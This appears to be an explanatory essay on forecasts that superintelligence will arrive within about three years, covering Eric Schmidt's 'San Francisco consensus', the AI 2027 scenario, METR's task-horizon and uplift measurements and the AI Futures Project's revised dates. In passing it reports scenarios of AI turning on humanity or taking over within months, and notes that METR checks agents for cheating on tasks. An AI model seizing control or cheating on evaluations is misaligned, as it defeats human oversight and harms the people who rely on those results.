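# Will superintelligence arrive within a few years? The short forecasts from Silicon Valley and the case for longer ones

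## What is predicted, by when, and how the prediction spread

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. No such system exists yet. Many people who build AI expect one within about three years. Others who follow the field closely expect one in six or seven years or in several decades, and some doubt that superintelligence will arrive as a single event.

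The short forecasts rest mainly on the idea that AI will take over the work of improving AI, so progress will no longer depend on how fast a few thousand human researchers can think. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011 and now advises governments and companies on AI, named this belief the San Francisco consensus. Futurism reported that he meant the name partly as a joke, because the people who held the belief all seemed to live in San Francisco.

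### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but speakers differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify. Some would apply the term to a system that can do the mental work of an ordinary adult. In an April 2025 talk, Schmidt described a system "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician", according to the transcript excerpt *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*. On a World Economic Forum podcast with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, the host introduced AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything".

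The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book that popularized the word "superintelligence", used it for a mind that far exceeds human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Fortune (2025) quoted his definition in a story about Schmidt's views on electricity, chips and the natural limit to AI. The story also quoted a recent LinkedIn post in which Schmidt described superintelligence as "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans".

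Schmidt's definition is much more demanding than Bostrom's. A machine meets Bostrom's if it far outdoes the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law, and so on through the professions. To meet Schmidt's, it would have to outdo all of humanity working together. Most forecasters have something like Bostrom's definition in mind, and we should expect later dates from anyone who uses Schmidt's.

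Recursive self-improvement is AI making better AI, which is then better at making AI. Suppose a model helps to design and test its successor, and the successor is a somewhat better researcher. The model after that then comes sooner or improves by more. If the gains grow with each round, the result is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progresses much faster than its historical rate. If the gains shrink instead, AI keeps improving without an explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

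A forecast horizon is the number of years between a forecast and the event it predicts. It means little without the date of the forecast. "Three years" means July 2028 if said in July 2025, and November 2029 if said in November 2026. A forecaster who repeats it every year is postponing the event each time. Forecasters also differ in how sure they are, so careful ones give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median can be later than the most likely year, because someone may think 2027 is more likely than any other single year and still think the event will probably happen after 2027.

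### A thousand researchers and a million agents

Schmidt told the story behind the short forecast most vividly in March 2026, in an onstage conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at the Abundance Summit (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

In Schmidt's scenario, a technology company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI agent (a program that carries out a long task without a person directing each step) that can do AI research. Copies of the agent need no housing, salary or personnel department, so the company can run as many as its electricity allows. Schmidt guesses a million, which would be a thousand times the number of human researchers. AI research suits such agents because researchers judge a new model by how it does on a set of tests, so an agent can try a change, check the result and keep whatever helped. Progress, already fast, then speeds up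 further. Schmidt calls this "essentially a superintelligence moment" and says, "The belief in San Francisco is this occurs within two to three years."

He reported the belief without endorsing it. He told the same audience that recursive self-improvement is "not happening yet", and that the science for fully human-like agents does not exist, though it is easy to convince yourself they are a year or two away. He had spent the previous week reviewing research on self-improvement and found that scientists disagreed about how to do it. Laboratory tests showed it working only in limited cases, which he compared to demos. His proposed test for the real thing was to instruct a system to start, learn everything, discover things and report what it learned, and he said "that query doesn't work yet".

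Schmidt thinks many people in San Francisco believe the short forecasts partly because they build software and see their own skill losing its value. He was a good programmer as a young man, and he thinks machines can now do everything he could do then. He described a programmer at a start-up who writes a specification and a test for what he wants built, starts the agents at seven in the evening, has dinner and goes to bed. The agents finish at about four in the morning. Similar work at Google would once have taken Schmidt ten programmers and six months.

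The anecdote is good evidence about programming but weaker evidence about research, because before dinner the young man decided what he wanted and wrote the test for whether the agents had succeeded. Much of research consists of those two tasks, and the million agents would have to do them too in order to replace the thousand researchers.

In an earlier interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Schmidt described a more gradual change. He said capabilities would build up month by month, with no single day on which people realised what had happened. He thought it reasonable to expect a new world of powerful agents "within five years, not 10".

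In his written account, *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt attributes three premises to most of the people who lead AI development. They believe in scaling laws, the observed pattern that models keep getting better as they get larger. They think the timetable is much shorter than people used to suppose, with many experts expecting superintelligence in two to five years. And they are confident that the benefits will be unprecedented. Schmidt compares this consensus with the postwar Keynesian consensus and the Washington consensus on free markets, both of which mixed observable truth with ideology. He adds that Silicon Valley has reason for humility because it was far too optimistic in the 2000s about what the internet would do to society.

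### Schmidt's dates

Schmidt has talked about the consensus many times, and the numbers change from talk to talk. So does the thing he is dating.

In April 2025, at an event of his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt said AGI would come "within three to five years". Superintelligence, meaning computers smarter than the sum of humans, would follow "within six years, just based on scaling". He described both forecasts as the consensus. Futurism nonetheless reported the AGI figure as Schmidt's own prediction, and much of the later coverage makes the same mistake, with headlines that present beliefs he relays from acquaintances as his own.

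Three months later he spoke at the RAISE Summit in Paris. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that a group of people in San Francisco have "all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world will change in two to six years, with three as the average. Sadki and the organisers' summary of the talk, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, both give six years as Schmidt's own, more conservative estimate, but they are paraphrasing him. In the words that Sadki quotes, six years is the far end of the group's range, and the only date Schmidt gives in the first person is for superintelligence: "I think this will occur within a decade." His test for superintelligence was whether it could prove something people know to be true with a proof that not even all humans together could understand. He also warned the audience that a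 consensus is only an agreement and may be false.

The LinkedIn post that Fortune quoted appeared that same month and contained a more modest prediction, that every field would have specialised AI "savants" within five years.

By December 2025, when Schmidt spoke at the Harvard Kennedy School, his milestone had become AI that learns on its own. "This is not true today," he said of such learning. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* gives his horizon as four years.

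Two reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest different timelines. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian write-up of an interview Schmidt gave to the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, says experts expect AGI in five to ten years. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026), posted at the end of November, the blogger Alex Mark shared a message from the social network X that quoted Schmidt as saying self-improvement is "occurring now, this month".

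| When | Milestone | Whose view | Horizon | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, equal to the smartest person in each field | The consensus | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 | *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, smarter than all humans together | The consensus | Within 6 years | By 2031 | *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* |
| July 2025 | "The entire world will change" | The consensus | 2–6 years, average 3 | 2027–2031, average 2028 | Sadki |
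| July 2025 | The same change | Schmidt, in paraphrase | About 6 years | About 2031 | RAISE Summit |
| July 2025 | AI savants in every field | Schmidt | Within 5 years | By 2030 | Fortune |
| July 2025 | Superintelligence, with proofs no human can follow | Schmidt | Within 10 years | By 2035 | Sadki |
| December 2025 | AI that learns on its own | Schmidt, as reported | Within 4 years | By the end of 2029 | The Harvard Crimson |
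| March 2026 | Superintelligence | The consensus | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 | The Singju Post |
| October 2026 (date of report) | AGI | Unnamed experts | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 | InternetUA |
| November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Schmidt, as quoted on X | None | Under way | Mark |

In these talks, the longer estimate is always six years, not "six or seven". The two paraphrases from Paris are the evidence for calling it Schmidt's personal view.

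In the column of implied dates, the San Francisco figure looks fairly steady. An average of three years in July 2025 and a range of two to three in March 2026 both point to 2028 or shortly after. Schmidt's dates are harder to reconcile because they depend on which milestone he is discussing. In December 2025 he allowed until the end of 2029 for AI that learns on its own. By March the consensus had superintelligence arriving in 2028 or early 2029, although self-learning is supposed to bring it about. The two forecasts are still compatible, since something that happens "within" four years may happen in one.

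The AGI figure from October is the hardest to reconcile with the other forecasts, because it puts AGI later than most of the dates for superintelligence. It is also weak evidence, since it comes from unnamed experts through a translated summary that InternetUA took from another Ukrainian site.

If the quotation saying that self-improvement has begun is accurate, Schmidt reversed himself in about eight months. In the same message he calls the gains from self-improvement "so shocking, I can't keep up with it" and mentions the moment when the slope changes, where the text breaks off. The message gives neither the place nor the occasion of the remarks, so they deserve much less trust than the March transcript.

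Even a perfect recording would not settle what Schmidt meant, because he has used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In April 2025 he told his audience that computers were writing 10 to 20 percent of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, and added, "That's called recursive self improvement." In that sense, it was already under way a year and a half before November 2026. In March 2026 he used the term for a machine that is told to learn everything and comes back with discoveries, which would be a startling new development. "Occurring now" could refer to either sense, or to something in between.

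### How the forecast spread

Schmidt named a view that the heads of AI companies had already begun to express in public. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. In March Anthropic told the US government to expect AI that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Hassabis was more cautious and told interviewers that year that AGI was five to ten years away.

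These statements came from people with something to sell, and few outside the industry paid them much attention. "AI 2027" did reach people outside the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025 as a story, with dates, about how an intelligence explosion might go. In one branch, AI turns on humanity, perhaps as early as 2030. In the other, a few technology magnates and US officials end up holding most of the power. In May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it.

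The year in the title of *AI 2027* spread more widely than the qualifications attached to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on a co-author's blog, explains that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing the whole story would have been annoying. The median had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier.

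The belief was also driving investment. At a summit in Berkeley in the summer of 2026, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's capital spending. Google alone was on course to spend about $200 billion on data centres and related equipment that year. Bao Yilong reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Sekhon conceded that AI revenue does not yet support spending on that scale and called the spending the largest scientific bet in the history of civilisation, ahead of the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

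Sadki had argued a year earlier that a belief held by people with so much capital is self-fulfilling, because investors put in money, talented people move and governments rush to respond. This is partly right, since money pays for chips and researchers, which bring any achievable milestone closer. But money cannot make a milestone achievable, and the size of the bet mostly shows how strongly the people placing it believe.

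It is now clear that the belief is common among them. Schmidt's evidence for a consensus was thin ("everyone I know, anyway"), but people outside his circle describe the same thing. In September 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith reported a widespread belief among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates that self-improving AI would suddenly take off. He was introducing *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a dissent he had commissioned for his blog. A month earlier, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) had covered the subject in TIME, under the question of whether to believe the builders who fear that progress will soon accelerate violently.

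Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the prediction to an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers on 17 October 2026, when he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told them (Clark 2026, in *Import AI 477*). He meant a time that researchers and novelists have long imagined, when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. He borrowed the word from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

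Clark thinks there was convincing evidence in 2026 that this has begun. His main reason is that AI systems have started to do original work in science, especially mathematics, and that most of the examples rely on a single underlying technology. He told his listeners to expect science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. He is claiming that a process has started, and one could agree with all of this without thinking superintelligence is three years away. He also tells his newsletter's readers that he is both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people causing them.

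Discussion was loudest in November, when METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Several forecasters revised their dates in response, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the revisions. The AI Futures Project changed its dates, as did the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job was holding it back. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defends his new view that superintelligence will come by 2030. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, went furthest, warning that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz's round-up also has a section on the many sceptics.

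When several forecasters revise their predictions in the same two weeks after reading the same report, most of the evidence behind their revisions comes from that one report. The revisions are still informative, because these people know the subject and some of them changed their minds despite their own earlier arguments. They would be stronger evidence if the forecasters had reached them independently.

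The press tends to pick the earliest date. On 19 November, the military news site Defense One ran *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline suggesting that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase gives the earliest date the experts think possible, and their median estimates can be years later.

### What forecasters now expect, and of what

A section of Mowshowitz's round-up is titled "Time Until What?" That is the right question to ask of every forecast, because some people who seem to disagree are predicting different events.

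Estimates of when recursive self-improvement starts differ. Clark says AI is already contributing to its own development. At the Berkeley summit, Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. Sekhon, at the same event, thought today's technology was nowhere near it. He uses the term to mean that a model redesigns its whole architecture and develops new models on its own, in a continuing cycle. Companies now use models to help design parts of other models, which he calls a precursor, much as engineers once used steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. All four may agree about what laboratories are doing now, but Clark counts the precursor as recursive self-improvement and Sekhon does not.

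AGI has the same problem, and the clearest example comes from two founders of DeepMind. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029, a large change from the five to ten years he was giving in 2025. Shane Legg sounds bolder still. According to Digg (2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by then at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure.

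But Legg's minimal AGI is an agent that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do, while Hassabis wants the full range of human abilities, including the rarest. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people could not pass that test, so a minimal AGI would not need to. Legg can therefore expect his milestone by the end of 2027, and Hassabis a harder one a year or two later, even if they agree about how fast AI is moving.

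Schmidt's odd October estimate of five to ten years may have a similar explanation. According to InternetUA, he told his Norwegian interviewer that a model given all the mathematics written up to 1902 could not discover general relativity, because AI does not yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data. His estimate is less surprising if AGI requires producing such knowledge.

Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, has moved its estimate for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the change in November 2026, also under the headline *'I was seriously wrong'*. "Superhuman" suggests superintelligence, so Sentinel's forecast is much stronger than Legg's, though the two dates are nearly the same. Sentinel's date roughly matches the San Francisco consensus as of March and is earlier than Patel's "by 2030", which allows two more years.

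Christiano's six to twelve months belongs on a separate list, because he was warning of something that could happen. A serious risk of it within a year is enough to justify his call for a pause, whether or not he thinks it the most likely outcome.

Some disagreements remain even after the milestones are sorted this way. In late November 2026, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines. Erdil's median for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These dates refer to different events, so the thirteen-year gap does not measure how much the two men disagree. Full automation is the more demanding event if it includes all the physical work that people do. Patel also asked both men about a single event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent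 than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50 percent and Erdil put it at around 20 percent.

That gap is real but smaller than the headline dates suggest. Both men thought a 20 percent chance was high enough that governments need a plan. They disagree most about the coming year. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about the speed of a person.

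## The case for superintelligence within about three years

Kokotajlo, Patel and Christiano give different dates, but they rely on much the same chain of reasoning. It has five premises:

1. AI takes over the coding in AI research.
2. AI then takes over the judgement too, such as choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean.
3. Automated research speeds up AI progress as a whole, even though experiments still need scarce computing power.
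4. The speed-up outlasts diminishing returns, which set in because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.
5. The resulting systems soon surpass the top experts in every field, including fields that have little in common with AI research.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33 percent chance.

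The section *Whether AI is already speeding up AI research* tests the first three premises. *Whether faster research keeps making itself faster* tests the fourth, and *Whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything* tests the fifth. The argument also assumes that companies will keep getting chips and money and that nobody will stop the work, which is tested in *Whether chips, power, money and deliberate restraint will slow progress*.

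The AI Futures Project defines milestones for the main stages. An automated coder, which would fulfil the first premise, is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, which would fulfil the second, is AI so good that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. A company could pass that point and still keep its people, because people and AI together might do better than either alone.

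Top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, fulfils the fifth premise and is superintelligence in the usual sense. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which superintelligence has to be "much better than the best humans" at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The dates come from estimates of how far along the chain AI already is and how fast it is moving, since the chain itself doesn't include a timeline.

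### Task time horizons

The best-known evidence for the first premise is METR's chart of task time horizons. An AI's task time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity experts, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating. METR plots the agent's success against task length and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards certain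 failure on the longest. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every task of that length. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do.

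METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which multiplies them by a little over three each year. In early 2026, after METR had revised its tasks, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, which multiplies horizons by about ten each year. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's coverage of those results. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

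If both figures are right and the fast trend holds, the horizon reaches a working month around July 2027 and a working year around July 2028. Anyone who expects full automation of AI research in 2027 must therefore think that the trend will steepen or that the job needs a horizon shorter than a working year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly argued, from older data that showed a slower trend, that most paths to full automation before 2028 seemed to need a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

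Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that three of the four capability measures it examined, including METR's time horizons, had sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, fitted the data best. Epoch AI thought the likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The two-line pattern looks more like a one-off gain than the start of an intelligence explosion, in which the trend would keep getting steeper.

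The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace of progress would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027. Companies had made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but further gains would get expensive once this training took up a large share of their computing power. As of November 2026 there was no sign of the slowdown, though the prediction also covers 2027.

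### What the horizons leave out

Some doubts about the chart concern its numbers. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. By May, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable because the set had too few hard tasks to distinguish good models from the best ones. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, which makes a figure of one working week more believable than it would have been in the spring.

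Long tasks are also hard to time, because few people attempt them and some fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of growth. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the doubling time itself could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

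*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens arguments that rely on the early part of the trend. It matters less for the recent part, because GPT-5 was already well past that easier range in 2025, and beyond it difficulty rises almost linearly with that logarithm.

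Doubts about what kind of work the tasks represent are harder to answer. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and for most of its history the chart included only tasks that a computer could score. METR compares the tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge, and it says agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the result as a whole. However, METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

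For the November update METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and the models did badly. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives a reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said he was not surprised.

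This is especially a problem for the second premise, because designing good tests is a large part of a researcher's job. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from a score of zero, because it has no doubling time.

An earlier METR study found something similar on a real research problem. Volunteers had spent almost two years finding ways to train a small language model faster, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had AI agents try to improve the already optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1 and 1.5 percent. Human volunteers need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each percent. The project's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas usable but called most of them parameter tweaking. These models are now a generation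 or more old, and they worked alone, so the study is weak evidence of what a good researcher can do with a current one.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding, despite its flaws. Such a forecast also depends on how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In the same post, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

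At the current pace, an arbitrary-looking threefold change in the required length moves the date by less than six months, and a tenfold mistake moves it by only about a year. This is the best reply to the complaint that nobody knows the required length, and it works as long as some finite length is enough. By August the group was no longer sure of that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether each doubling will come sooner than the one before, and that the answer can shift the forecast enormously.

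### From task length to uplift

So Lifland and colleagues chose a more direct measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies write software with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume this extra speed grows exponentially.

In August, for example, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of the extra speed (uplift minus 1) at five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives an automated coder in May 2028.

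The inputs are uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to three and a half months after allowing for one unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to colleagues. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in its study.

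Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their own uplift, as the team admits. But a constant exaggeration would barely change the growth rate, so the method fails only if the exaggeration has been growing. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the team found encouraging. The team was still unsure, and in August its three authors' median forecasts ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

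### Why a doubling of progress implies a much larger uplift

When AI makes researchers more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller factor. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI caused most of that speedup, it must have far more than doubled the researchers' productivity.

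The day after the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in it, estimated how much faster research methods would have to improve for total progress to double in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods, which make each unit of computing power go further. If computing power grows at its old rate and total progress doubles in speed, methods must improve more than twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if better methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

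Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses an economic formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then adds an allowance for diminishing returns, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at an uplift of perhaps 10.

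Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Cotra says this matches her own figure surprisingly well, though she calls her figure very uncertain. She explains that an uplift of 10 is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

The agreement between the two numbers offers limited reassurance, because Cotra's figure depends on METR's doubling and on a formula she chose for its simplicity. If experimental compute matters more than labour, the required uplift is much higher than what the staff report, and the doubling becomes harder to believe. Still, the calculation shows that making researchers twice as fast would barely speed up AI progress, so the third premise requires AI to do most of the research.

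The essay *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would need a task horizon of about six months to double the pace of a company's research, and that it would reach this around early 2028. METR reported a doubling when the best public models had a horizon of about a week. Anthropic's internal models are stronger, but they would need to be almost a year and a half ahead of the trend to have a six-month horizon. Either the reported doubling is an overestimate, or AI becomes useful in a research lab at a much shorter task horizon than expected.

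### Six ways to date a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's estimate and rebuilt its forecast around it within five days. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone accounted for an acceleration of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It then tried six ways of forecasting what comes next.

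The simplest method extrapolates research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that AI progress will continue at its recent rate, with no further speedup from automation, and estimates when AI's taste will be good enough for a superhuman AI researcher. Leaving out further acceleration is cautious in one respect, but the forecast still depends on the recent rate continuing, and that rate is well above the historical one.

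Extrapolating self-reported uplift applies the August method to research labour. The team thinks an exponential curve may understate how fast uplift is growing and the self-reports may overstate how large it is. These errors would bias the forecast in opposite directions.

The third method extends the trend in a chart Anthropic has published, which shows how its research tasks are spread across levels of automation, from those that people do themselves to those that AI handles. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude, Anthropic's AI, would be leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

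The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Uplift has grown so quickly that each extra point on the index must now multiply it by more than it used to. The team extends that increase in a straight line. It gets December 2027 if Anthropic's self-reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because all the growth would then have happened in a shorter time.

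The fifth method is a toy model built by Tom Davidson, who researches intelligence explosions. In it, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software can keep progress accelerating without extra chips. That condition is close to the fourth premise, so the model shows how fast progress would be if the premise were true, but it cannot be evidence for the premise.

Finally, the AI Futures Project ran its full model, which simulates how automation feeds back into progress. The team used its existing range of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026.

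| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress keeps its recent pace and does not accelerate further | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks automated | Anthropic's automation trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the capabilities index | Each point goes on adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
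| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered | Runs match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The second forecast is more startling because it leaves only months between an AI that excels at AI research and one that excels at everything. But the three-year case does not require progress that fast. Even the latest date from the six methods, mid-2028, leaves more than a year for the last step before the end of 2029.

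The six methods roughly agree, but they are closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence than to six. Most of them draw on Anthropic's data about itself, two use the same self-reports, and the research taste method is a simplified version of the full model. If Anthropic's progress has been faster for some temporary reason, nearly all of them are wrong for the same reason.

The full model's date deserves the least weight. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The filter therefore discarded almost all of the model's runs and kept a few extreme ones. Those runs are a good guide if the model's structure was right and an unlikely outcome simply happened, but if the structure was wrong, they may have reached 1.7 for reasons unrelated to what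 is happening at Anthropic. The team looked for the mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion.

In the median surviving run, AI had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding two months later that models could not design one useful test, unless the companies' internal models have much better judgement than the public ones. The February date moves later when the team also requires the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the surviving runs.

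A result so unlikely under the model may instead mean that the measurement is off. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year. When a rough measurement contradicts a considered forecast, the sensible estimate usually lies between them. A speed-up of 1.4 times, for example, would still be remarkable, but it would not justify filtering the model to match 1.7.

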